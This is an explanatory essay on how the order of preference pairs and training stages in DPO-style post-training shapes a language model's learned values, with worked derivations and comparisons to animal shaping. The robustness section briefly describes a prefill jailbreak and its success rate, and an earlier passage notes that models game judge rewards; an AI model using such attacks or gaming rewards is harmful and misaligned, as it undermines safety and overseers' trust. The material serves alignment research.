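# What the order of preference data does to the values a language model learns

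## Preference training, curricula and operant conditioning

Preference training adjusts how a language model answers. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have a person or another model judge which is better, and train the model so that the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Developers use this training to make chatbots more helpful, set their tone, and teach them to refuse harmful requests.

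Preference pairs usually reach the model in random order. Some researchers instead arrange them from easy to hard, on the theory that learners handle difficult cases better after seeing clear ones. Schoolteachers and animal trainers also work this way. Animal training experiments provide a long record of what works and what fails when someone builds up a behavior in steps. It is much less clear whether the order of preference data changes the values a language model ends up with.

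### The sequence of training stages

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not especially likely to answer questions. All later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference optimization typically follows, and many developers add reinforcement learning in which a program checks the result, for instance by running a unit test on code. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why*, writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste and checkable rewards teach judgment. *WildTrace* (2026) also lists SFT, preference optimization and reinforcement learning as the usual parts of a current training recipe.

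The sequence varies, though. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe an Amazon recipe that begins with SFT on nine million examples, followed by six stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and ends with preference training. They put preference training last because a judge's opinion of an open-ended answer is the reward a model can most easily game, and a late stage limits how long the model trains on it. They also warn that this order does not protect earlier gains, since every later stage updates the same parameters. Their model scored 67.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, right after the stage that trained that skill, and 65.6 percent at the end of the pipeline, a small drop that may be noise.

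So order enters twice, once in the arrangement of whole stages and once in the arrangement of pairs inside the preference stage.

### One preference pair, step by step

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation gives a simple example of a preference pair, in which the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". Real pairs are longer and less clear-cut, and the label only ranks the two answers against each other. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that in PKU-SafeRLHF, a popular safety dataset, a judge model classed 82.2 percent of the chosen answers as unsafe, which means they were chosen only because the rejected answers were worse.

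The older route from such pairs to a trained model has an intermediate step. Developers fit a separate reward model that predicts the judges' choices, then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the reward model. Their derivation begins with the quantity that the reinforcement learning step already maximizes:

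$$\text{expected reward} \;-\; \beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken right after SFT. The KL divergence measures how much the probabilities the two models give to answers differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that difference. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

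This problem has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward. To turn these products into probabilities, one divides each of them by their sum over all possible answers, $Z(x)$. Nobody can compute that sum in practice. But one can turn the relation around and solve it for the reward. Take the best model's probability for an answer, divide it by the reference model's, and multiply the logarithm of that ratio by β: this is the reward, except for an added $\beta \log Z(x)$, and the awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the reward of one answer from that of another answer to the same prompt and it cancels. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of how people choose between two options, needs only this difference. It puts the probability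 that a judge picks the chosen answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$ at $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big)$$

The ratio $\rho_w$ is the chosen answer's probability under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer. Subtracting $\log \rho_l$ from $\log \rho_w$ and multiplying by β gives the reward margin. The function σ turns the margin into a predicted probability that the judge would pick the chosen answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the probability is close to 1.

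For example, suppose the reference model gives "blue" a probability of 0.20 and "green" 0.05. Training starts from a copy of the reference, so both ratios equal 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. Every pair in the dataset starts from that same loss, however obvious or subtle it is. Suppose that after some steps "blue" has risen to 0.40 and "green" has dropped to 0.01. The odds of "blue" over "green" have risen tenfold. With β at 0.1, the Hugging Face default, the margin is now 0.23 and the loss 0.58.

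With β at 0.5, the same shift would give a margin of 1.15 and a loss of 0.27. With β at 0.1, the odds would have to shift by a factor of 100,000 to reach that margin. A lower β therefore allows more movement, because the loss keeps falling noticeably even when the model is already far from its reference. With a high β, most of the possible reduction in loss happens while the model is still close to the reference.

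Rafailov and colleagues derive the gradient and show that each training step pushes the parameters toward raising the probability of the chosen answer and lowering that of the rejected one, with the push scaled by a weight. Apart from the constant β, that weight is σ applied to the negative of the margin. It is 0.5 when training starts, 0.44 after the tenfold shift above (with β at 0.1), and close to zero once the margin is large. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a large margin therefore barely changes it, so the effect of each pair depends on which pairs came before it.

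The loss can also improve when both answers become less likely. If the probability of "blue" falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and that of "green" from 0.05 to 0.0025, the margin is again 0.23. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this among DPO's core problems and mentions work suggesting that the freed probability goes to answers outside the training data. This matters a good deal for anyone interested in values, because a growing margin on the training pairs doesn't show what the model has started to write instead.

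In standard DPO, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, the reference model stays fixed and the trainer draws pairs uniformly at random, so nobody chooses their order.

### Curricula

A curriculum is a deliberate order of training examples, usually from easy to hard. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) describes one by a difficulty score for each example, a pacing function that sets how many examples are available at each step, and a choice of easy first, hard first or random order. For preference pairs, the difficulty score might be the gap between the two answers' ratings.

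*A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) traces curriculum learning to work by Selfridge and colleagues, but the best-known early experiment is in Elman's *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with relative clauses and subject-verb agreement. When it received the full mixture from the start, the network failed even on its training sentences. Elman then divided the training into five phases, starting with 10,000 simple sentences, adding a growing proportion of complex ones, and ending with 10,000 sentences that were all complex. This time the network learned the grammar and could also handle new sentences.

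*Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, a direct reply to Elman's result, reports evidence that recurrent networks do not need simplified input at the start. Elman had also acknowledged that some problems require a network to "start big", because a network that sees only part of the data gets stuck on a wrong generalization.

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues formally defined the strategy in *Curriculum Learning* (2009). In one experiment, a network learned to classify images of rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It did best when it spent the first half of the available training time on only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. To test whether the network did better simply because it had seen more images, the researchers trained another on both sets mixed together, and it still did significantly worse. This control matters because a curriculum often changes which examples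 a model trains on as well as their order.

Their definition is stricter than everyday usage. Each example has a weight that may rise but never fall during training, the mixture must grow more varied, and every example must have full weight by the end, so easy examples are never dropped. Elman's schedule breaks this rule because its last phase contained no simple sentences. The survey therefore offers a looser definition, under which any planned sequence of reweightings is a curriculum. Preference training needs the looser definition, but when a schedule drops the easy pairs, the later data may not maintain what the model learned from them.

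### Terms from operant conditioning

Bengio and colleagues remark that animal trainers routinely use the same idea and call it shaping. The term comes from operant conditioning, the study of how consequences change behavior, which B. F. Skinner founded in the 1930s. Reinforcement is a consequence, such as food, that makes the behavior before it more frequent. Shaping means reinforcing closer and closer approximations to a target behavior. A trainer who wants a rat to press a lever may first feed it for turning toward the lever, then only for approaching it, then only for touching it. Extinction is the decline of a trained behavior once reinforcement stops.

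In operant conditioning, a rat has to act before anyone can reinforce it. DPO on a fixed dataset instead raises the relative probability of an answer that is already written, often by another model, and the model in training does not act at all. On-policy training, in which a model learns from answers it has just produced, is closer to operant conditioning.

### Learned values and three kinds of robustness

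The evidence on preference training consists of what models write and do, so "learned values" here means the stable tendencies a model shows in value-laden answers and actions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treat values as hidden positions behind a model's answers to questions that call for judgment, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", rather than factual questions, such as what the current immigration rate is. They infer each position from the stance of many answers on the same topic.

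Stability is the hardest part of the definition to meet. A model that refuses a request in one wording but complies with a paraphrase has learned to respond to the wording. Two models can also behave identically on every test prompt and differently on the next one, so it matters how well a trained tendency holds up and what it holds up against.

A model's refusal of harmful requests may have to hold on unfamiliar prompts, or on adversarial prompts designed to break it. Kumar and colleagues test the first with three public collections of harmful requests. They checked that these requests differ from the training data, and found that kinds of harm that each made up less than 5 percent of the training prompts accounted for 39 percent of the test prompts. A prefill attack is an example of the second, in which the attacker writes the opening words of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.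 Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. After ordinary DPO, the open model Yi-1.5-9B gave harmful answers to only 2.1 percent of the requests in AdvBench, one of the three collections, but the prefill attack succeeded 34.2 percent of the time.

Robustness to further training is a separate matter because the parameters themselves change. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which even modest fine-tuning compromised a model's safety. This risk arises even without an attacker, whenever a model goes through another training stage after preference training or a customer adapts it.

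Papers on preference training most often report a benchmark win rate, which measures none of these. It is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline answer. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare models' summaries of forum posts with summaries that people had written. DPO won about 61 percent of the time, against 57 percent for the standard reinforcement learning method. When given a simple instruction, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than human raters did. A win rate can be useful, but it reflects the judge's taste in answers, and even a high one on unfamiliar prompts would not show whether the model had kept a particular refusal or opinion.

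A fair test of order changes only the sequence of the pairs. Both runs start from the same model, use the same β and reference model, and see the same pairs equally often. The test also needs several repetitions, because results can vary widely by chance. Kumar and colleagues ran ordinary DPO three times on another open model, Qwen3-8B, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the pairs and the initial values of the trainable weights. The rate of harmful answers on AdvBench averaged 45.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. Any effect of an easy-to-hard schedule has to be distinguishable from this variation. The testable question is whether, with the same pairs and the same amount of training, order changes the values a model shows on unfamiliar prompts, under attack and after further training.

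## Why order can change the result of training at all

The order of preference pairs can affect the result of training only because real training falls short of ideal conditions. The DPO loss is an average over pairs, so it doesn't depend on their order. If the reference model stayed fixed, training continued until the loss was as low as possible, and only one model had that lowest loss, then a shuffled run and an easy-to-hard run would produce the same model.

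### Stages in the ideal case

Some developers train in stages and reset the reference model to the current model before each one. Order looks more important here, because every stage starts from whatever the previous stage produced. In the ideal case it still drops out. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $r_k$ the reward that best fits the preferences in stage $k$. The exact solution from the DPO derivation, applied to a single stage, is

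$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r_k(x,y)/\beta}$$

One can replace $\pi_{k-1}$ by the same expression for the stage before it, and go on like this back to the original model. The exponentials multiply, so their exponents add. After $K$ stages the result is

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\; e^{\,(r_1(x,y) + r_2(x,y) + \dots + r_K(x,y))/\beta}$$

The rewards from the stages are added together, so the order of the stages doesn't change the sum. For example, suppose the original model favors "blue" over "green" at odds of 4 to 1, one stage triples these odds, and another halves them. The odds go from 4 to 12 to 6 in one order and from 4 to 2 to 6 in the other.

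Training in stages differs from pooling all the data in one run. Suppose two stages contain the same preferences, judges pick one answer over another three times out of four, and β is 1. A pooled run multiplies the odds of that answer by 3. Two stages multiply them by 9, because the reference model is reset to the first stage's result and the second stage multiplies the odds by 3 again. An experiment that compares staged training with an ordinary shuffled run therefore changes more than the order.

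In *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) proved that the order of training stages doesn't change the ideal result for a family of methods that includes DPO. They wanted to measure how much each source of preference data contributes to a model without training a separate model on every combination of sources. In their proof, the loss depends only on how far training shifts the log-probability of one answer relative to another. The ideal shift for a source is therefore the same whichever model training starts from, and the shifts from several sources add up to the same total in any order.

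The theorem assumes that each source's loss has a finite minimum, that only one set of relative shifts reaches it, and that training reaches that minimum at every stage.

Ordinary DPO data break the first assumption. Most datasets give each pair a single label, so in the data the chosen answer wins 100 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can match 100 percent only with an infinite difference in reward, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. According to *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024), preferences are usually deterministic, and DPO then overfits the data and ignores its KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) warns that DPO may converge to a model that always gives the same answer. Identity preference optimization (IPO), a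 variant of DPO, avoids the problem by setting a finite target for each pair's margin.

The loss is also unlikely to have a unique minimum. A dataset with two answers per prompt does not constrain the many other answers a model could give, so models that differ widely in those answers can have the same loss.

### Two pairs in two orders

Real training also stops early. Tamine and colleagues trained on each source for at most three passes, and pretraining usually makes only one pass over the data. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) notes that when a model sees each example once, the order can affect which examples shape each stage of training. Two preference pairs are enough to show how this changes the result.

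Suppose the reward for an answer depends only on its politeness and its truthfulness. The vector $w$ holds the weights that the model gives to these two features, in that order, and both start at 0. For each pair, $d$ is the chosen answer's scores on the two features minus the rejected answer's. In an easy pair the chosen answer is better on both counts, with $d = (2, 1)$. In a hard pair the chosen answer is more truthful but less polite, with $d = (-1, 1)$. The margin of a pair is $w \cdot d$, the politeness weight times the politeness difference plus the same product for truthfulness. One gradient step of size 1 on the logistic loss adds

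$$\sigma(-w \cdot d)\; d$$

to the weights.

If the easy pair comes first, its margin is 0, so σ is 0.5 and the weights move to (1, 0.5). The hard pair now has a margin of −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the model ranks it the wrong way round. This makes σ 0.62, and the step adds (−0.62, 0.62) to the weights. The table gives the result for both orders.

| Order | Weights after one step | Final weights (politeness, truthfulness) | Margin of easy pair | Margin of hard pair |
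|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pair first | (1.00, 0.50) | (0.38, 1.12) | 1.88 | 0.74 |
| Hard pair first | (−0.50, 0.50) | (0.74, 1.12) | 2.61 | 0.38 |

Both runs end up ranking both training pairs correctly, but one gives politeness about twice as much weight as the other does. As a result, they can rank a new pair differently. Suppose one answer is two points more polite than another and one point less truthful. The easy-first weights score the more polite answer 0.37 lower than the other, and the hard-first weights score it 0.37 higher. Measuring accuracy on the training pairs would not reveal this difference.

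The later pair has the larger effect in this example because the two pairs conflict. Whichever pair comes first is trained on neutral weights and gets a factor of 0.5. Its update pushes the other pair's margin below zero, so the other pair gets a factor of 0.62, and no later step undoes any of that pair's effect.

A pair that agrees with earlier ones instead gets a smaller weight. If the easy pair comes first and the next pair has a difference of (1, 1), that next pair already has a margin of 1.5 when the model trains on it, and its factor is only 0.18. This shrinking weight is called gradient saturation. In an easy-to-hard curriculum, hard pairs that resemble the easy ones may therefore change the model very little. Hard pairs that contradict the easy ones change it more than they would have at the start, but at most twice as much, because the factor starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1.

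Long training can remove the gap between the two orders. Adding a penalty of 0.05 times the squared length of $w$ to the summed loss of the two pairs makes the loss bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point at about (0.20, 2.09). Training then goes through both pairs many times. If a step on one pair lowers the other's margin too far, the other pair's factor rises and its next step moves the weights back. Both orders end at the lowest point as long as the step size gradually shrinks toward zero. Without the penalty, the loss has no lowest point, because scaling up any weights that rank both pairs correctly lowers it further.

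The loss of a language model is not convex (shaped like a single bowl), even with a penalty added. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) states that order does not affect the final solution when the loss is convex, but that in a neural network it can determine which of many low regions training settles into.

### Shared parameters

The two pairs interfere with each other because both depend on the politeness weight and the truthfulness weight. A language model's parameters are shared in the same way, on a far larger scale. For small steps, a short formula describes the effect. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the loss on two batches of data, and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The matrices $H_A$ and $H_B$ contain the second derivatives of the loss, and so describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move. A step on A moves the parameters by $-\eta g_A$, and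 this changes the gradient on B by about $-\eta H_B g_A$ before B has its turn. Working out the opposite order in the same way and subtracting gives

$$\theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \;\approx\; \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

where $\theta_{AB}$ stands for the parameters after a step on A and then one on B. If the two batches depended on separate parameters, both products would be zero and order would make no difference. For the politeness example, the formula predicts that the easy-first run ends with a politeness weight 0.375 lower than the hard-first run and with the same truthfulness weight. The actual difference in politeness is 0.367, so the formula works well even though a step of size 1 is hardly small.

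Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, tested whether this two-step formula is useful over a whole training run. The experiments trained small image classifiers on two tasks, A and B, in both orders. How much of task A a network forgot almost exactly tracked the difference in its loss on A between the two orders, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong points out that this is nearly true by construction. A network ends training near the optimum for the task it learned last, so the gap between the two orders is the damage that later training does to an earlier task.

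Kwapong also tested how well the size of the bracketed term during the first 20 steps on B predicted the final gap on A. The correlation was 0.68 to 0.83 when the network had learned A well. When it had only half learned A, the correlation fell to 0.03 in one setting and 0.29 in another. Preference training that makes only a pass or two over its data may be closer to the half-learned case, so the formula may not predict much there.

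### Learning rates and optimizer memory

Most training runs lower the learning rate as they go, which gives early data more influence. Suppose the second step in the politeness example is half the size of the first. The easy-first run then ends at (0.69, 0.81) and the hard-first run at (0.12, 0.81). Putting the easy pair first now gives the higher politeness weight, whereas it gave the lower one when the steps were equal.

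The learning rate also changes the effect of order in pretraining. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining* (2025), Luo, Sun and colleagues describe the learning rate as an implicit importance weight on each example. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens (pieces of text), sorted from low to high quality. Sorting clearly beat random order when the learning rate stayed constant. The advantage shrank when the rate fell in the usual way, and shrank further with a longer decay or a lower final rate.

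*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that vary when a fixed amount of mathematical text enters training. With a learning rate that fell throughout, models did better on mathematics when this text came early, mixed with ordinary web text. With a constant rate, they did best when all of it came at the end. Early data gets larger steps when the rate falls, but later training can weaken its effect. Which effect matters more depends on the learning-rate schedule.

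It is therefore only roughly true that later data has more influence. In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) measured how well a finished model did on each batch of its training data, in the order the batches were used. In one model, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70 percent of training. The model did best on batches from before the drop, and when the researchers tried placing a block of code-heavy text at various points in training, it also helped most there. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) found that very early data, used when gradients are still large and unstable, keeps more influence than data from the middle of training.

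All of these results come from pretraining. Preference training is much shorter and starts from a model that already writes well, so the exact pattern may not carry over. But the learning rate also scales every gradient step in preference training. If it falls during an easy-to-hard curriculum, the model trains on the hard pairs at the lowest learning rates.

The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, can also make order matter more. Plain gradient descent uses only the current gradient. AdamW, which most developers use for language models, keeps a running average of recent gradients, so each gradient affects several updates. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, showed that over a short stretch of training, halving the learning rate cuts the gap between the results of two orders to about a quarter with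 plain gradient descent, but only to about half with AdamW. This is because, with AdamW, a gradient early in the stretch has had more time to act by the end of it. In a typical stretch of 16 steps, the effective weight of a gradient falls from 0.815 at the first position to 0.100 at the last.

Random reshuffling can average this effect out over a long run, but the effect can still decide a close comparison. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 random orders for each mixture. The average difference in loss between the mixtures was tiny. When Sweeney compared one random order of each, the sign of the difference flipped 16.5 percent of the time at the lowest learning rate and 43.7 percent at the highest. Sweeney's formula for the number of repetitions implies that a reliable comparison at the highest rate would take roughly 175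 random orders per mixture, which is more than most studies of preference curricula could run.

### Nine preference sources in different orders

Tamine and colleagues also measured how far actual preference training departs from their order-free theorem. They divided UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, into nine sources based on where the prompts came from, such as TruthfulQA or the chat collection ShareGPT. Each pair contained the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers to a prompt. They trained four small models, the smallest with 135 million parameters, on groups of three, six and nine sources. They trained on one source at a time, reset the reference model after each, and tried three orders for every group. The main experiments used IPO, which suits the theorem better than DPO because it has a finite target margin.

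Two trained models were compared on 512 held-out pairs. Each model's preference for the better answer was calculated as a difference in log-probabilities, and the distance between the models was the average amount by which these preferences differed. Each model was also trained three times with the data in the same order but with different random seeds, to measure the ordinary variation between runs.

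Reordering the data never changed a model more than twice as much as retraining it did. Repeating the experiment with DPO on two of the models showed the same pattern. On the smallest model, staged training and a pooled run on the same data differed by 1.2 to 1.4 times the ordinary variation and ranked only 1.3 to 3.0 percent of the held-out pairs differently.

This is good evidence that order effects can be small in preference training, even when training stops well short of the optimum, but it doesn't show that they are absent. If order had no effect, the ratio should be close to 1, so a ratio near 2 may reflect a real difference. An average over 512 pairs can also hide a large change on a few prompts that involve values. All nine sources come from one dataset, so they probably conflict less than safety and helpfulness data can, and the two-pair example suggests that later data counts for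 more because it conflicts with earlier data. The researchers also changed the order of whole sources rather than sorting pairs by difficulty, and scored fixed answers rather than text the models wrote.

### Traces of training order inside the model

Two models can behave alike and still differ internally because of the order of their training. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for traces of this order inside a model whose training order they had chosen. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, such as dates of birth and occupations, and replaced each name with a meaningless alias so that the model could not use what it already knew. They split the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes over each.

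After training, the researchers asked the model about the aliases with a question it had not seen in training, and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. In a two-dimensional projection, the average activations for the six groups lay along a straight line, in exactly the order of training. Four separate runs with different aliases gave roughly parallel lines. The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the activations as input. A probe could distinguish aliases in the first group from those in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, even for aliases it had not been trained on. Neighboring groups were harder to distinguish.

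The trace mostly reflects how recently the model trained on a group of data. When the researchers trained on one of the earlier groups again as a seventh stage, that group moved to the recent end of the line. But recency does not explain all of it. In another experiment, they followed the six stages with 30 passes over all the data in random order, so that every group was equally recent. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, still clearly above the 50 percent expected by chance. When they mixed the data from the start, accuracy was 50 percent. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence explained little of the effect.

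This trace may persist because many settings of the parameters fit the mixed data equally well. The researchers suggest that gradient descent does not tend to remove a distinction that does not increase the loss. Further training on shuffled data may therefore leave some effects of an earlier order in place.

The experiment concerns facts about invented names, however, not preferences or values. Each person also belonged to only one group, whereas the easy and hard pairs in a preference curriculum often cover the same topics. In a variant closer to that situation, the researchers included every person in both stages, but with different kinds of questions in each. Probes then identified a particular question's stage only about 60 percent of the time, and this weaker trace disappeared after mixed training.

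A trace in the activations also need not affect what a model does. After additional fine-tuning to name the stage in which it had learned an alias, a model could do so with about 80 percent accuracy, so the information is available to it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that models ordinarily use this information. They suggest that a model might use it to recognize and resist recently inserted beliefs, but they did not test this. The equivalent experiment for values would be to train models on the same preference pairs in different orders, continue training them on the pairs mixed together, and check whether their answers to value-laden questions still differed.

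## Shaping by successive approximation, and when it is needed

The order of tasks can decide whether an animal learns a behavior at all, because a trainer can reinforce only what the animal does. Neuroscience laboratories often begin with long periods of shaping, and some tasks would remain unlearned without it, according to *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2024). *Sequential learning in the form of shaping* (Krueger, 2011) describes Pliny, a rat that Skinner trained in the 1930s to pull a string, take the marble this released, carry it to the top of a tube and drop it in. An untrained rat never does this, so a trainer who waited for the whole sequence would have nothing to reward.

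Whether a language model needs shaping depends on whether it, too, has to produce a behavior before training can strengthen it.

### The procedure

Skinner's 1951 article *How to Teach Animals* is the classic description of shaping for general readers. In its first exercise, the trainer gets a dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. Food alone is too slow a reward, because a delay of even one second destroys much of its effect. The trainer therefore sounds a toy clicker just before giving each piece of food, until the dog turns to the food as soon as it hears the click. The click can then mark the exact movement that earned the food.

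Then the trainer watches what the dog does by itself. If it just sits, the trainer clicks for any movement. Next, the trainer clicks only when the dog turns toward the cupboard, and the dog soon faces it most of the time. After that, the dog has to move closer to earn a click, then bring its nose near the handle, and finally touch it. If the trainer holds back clicks for too long, the dog may stop facing the cupboard, and the trainer should go back to reinforcing that. Skinner thought even a beginner would usually need no more than five minutes.

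A second exercise shows why raising the criterion works. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the far wall and clicks whenever the dog's head rises above it. Soon the dog's head is above the line more often, and the trainer picks a higher one. This works because the height of the dog's head varies, and clicking for the upper part of that range moves the whole range up. The next line has to lie within the new range, or the dog will never earn a click.

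Each new criterion also ends the reward for the previous step. Once only approaching the cupboard earns a click, facing it is no longer rewarded and begins to weaken. Krueger describes this extinction as one of the two components of shaping, alongside selective reinforcement. Extinction removes earlier steps that the animal no longer needs, and it makes behavior more variable, so a closer approximation is more likely to occur. But it can also eliminate the behavior that the next step builds on.

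Krueger, drawing on earlier work by Platt, describes two ways to set the criterion. A trainer can use an absolute standard, such as the line on the wall, but the animal may then earn very few rewards. Or the trainer can reward a fixed share of attempts, such as the best 10 percent, however poor they are. Preference labels resemble the second method, because a judge picks the better of two answers even when both are bad. This is why most of the chosen answers in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe. An animal trainer would then collect new attempts from the improved animal and pick the best of those, but a fixed dataset contains no new attempts, so its standard never rises.

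### How large a step to take

Skinner later wrote, in a passage on teaching machines, that each step should be so small that the student can always take it (quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 13*, 2022). Experiments with pigeons suggest that this can be too cautious. Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues, in *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, rewarded pecks at one place in a strip ten inches wide and moved the rewarded place back and forth. Shifts of half an inch to three inches changed where the birds pecked, and larger shifts moved them further. Moving the rewarded place after 25 rewards worked about as well as moving it after 400.

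These pigeons already pecked, however, and their pecks probably varied enough in position for some to land in the new place. Large steps are riskier when the next behavior is rare. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* (Tong, Murthy and Reddy, 2025) studied this with simulated learners that had to perform a sequence of actions and received a reward only at the end. If the sequence has ten actions and an untrained learner gets each one right 15 percent of the time, it will complete the sequence about six times in a billion attempts. If earlier training has made the first nine actions reliable, it will succeed 15 percent of the time, which is often enough to learn from.

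The simplest teacher in these simulations added one action whenever the learner's success rate passed a threshold. It worked well when the untrained learner had a good chance of getting each new action right, and it failed abruptly when that chance fell below about 15 percent. After each addition, the learner still performed the old actions correctly but usually received no reward for them. The learned values of those actions fell, starting with the most recent action and spreading back to the earlier ones. If the new action succeeded often enough, fresh rewards restored the values. Otherwise the learner lost almost everything it had learned.

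To find a better strategy, Tong and colleagues used a planning algorithm that estimated the learner's hidden state and looked several moves ahead. It repeatedly returned to easier tasks. The researchers then searched for a simple rule that did nearly as well:

- If the success rate is high, raise the difficulty.
- If it is lower but still improving, stay at the same level.
- If it is falling, go back a level.

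A learner goes back a stage when its performance is getting worse, so one that is struggling but improving stays where it is. The same rule worked for neural networks that learned to follow a broken odor trail. Networks that practiced only on the hardest trails never reached a reward in about 1,000 rounds of training. The rule also worked better than choosing difficulty levels at random. The researchers have not yet tried it on animals, but they note that experimenters who train mice to run along virtual corridors often have to return to an earlier stage.

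Very small steps also waste the teacher's time on checking performance at levels the learner could have skipped. Staying on one step for too long could also make the next one harder. Krueger notes that with practice, a behavior shrinks to the least effort that still earns the reward and varies less, so a trainer sees fewer of the unusual attempts that could serve as the next approximation. This may not always be a serious problem, since the pigeons' pecking still moved after 400 rewards in one place.

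### Easy discriminations before hard ones

Animals can also learn to tell two similar things apart by starting with a pair that differs more clearly. *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* credits Pavlov with showing this in dogs, but later researchers discuss Lawrence's 1952 study most. In the usual design, one group of animals trains only on the hard discrimination. Another trains for the same total time but starts with an easy discrimination of the same kind, and it learns the hard one faster.

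Lawrence explained the effect by attention, arguing that the easy problem teaches the animal which feature matters. The main alternative was generalization, in which the animal carries over its preference to similar-looking stimuli. Turney (1976), in *The easy-to-hard effect*, tried to distinguish the two explanations using rats and striped patterns. The easy problem was to choose between horizontal and vertical stripes, and the hard one was to choose between stripes at 30 and 60 degrees. Control rats spent 16 days on the hard problem, while the others spent 6 days on the easy problem and then 10 on the hard one.

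For some rats, the correct hard pattern was the one more like the pattern they had learned to choose in the easy problem. A rat rewarded for choosing horizontal stripes later had to choose the 30-degree stripes, which are closer to horizontal. These rats clearly did better than the controls. Other rats had to choose the 60-degree stripes after learning to choose horizontal ones, and they did worse than the controls for all ten days. In another experiment, both hard patterns were equally far from horizontal, one sloping left and the other right, and practice on the easy problem didn't help. If the rats had mainly learned to attend to the angle of the stripes, the practice should have helped in all three cases.

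The second experiment had only ten rats per group, and other results point toward attention as the cause. Edmunds cites a classic pigeon experiment by Mackintosh and Little, in which the benefit of easy training survived a reversal of the correct answers, and a later experiment that found something similar in people. The cause remains in dispute and may differ between tasks.

Generalization has a fairly direct counterpart in preference training, since a gradient step on one pair also changes the margins of similar pairs. Suppose the easy pairs teach a model to refuse plainly dangerous requests. This should help if the hard pairs are dangerous requests in more innocent wording, because the refusals should carry over. But the hard pairs might instead be harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The chosen answer then helps the user, and the easy pairs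 have trained the opposite response. Later training can correct this, but only if it includes enough of these harmless requests.

The standard easy-to-hard experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of order. The control animals never see the easy problem, so easy examples might help just as much if the trainer mixed them in throughout. A test of order would need a third group that receives both problems in a random sequence.

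### A shaped neural network

Krueger and Dayan (2009), in *Flexible shaping*, applied the method to a neural network. The network had to learn the 12-AX task, in which it sees a stream of digits and letters. It must answer "target" to an X straight after an A if the last digit was a 1, or to a Y straight after a B if the last digit was a 2. It must answer "distractor" to everything else. It therefore has to remember a digit over a long stretch and a letter for a single step.

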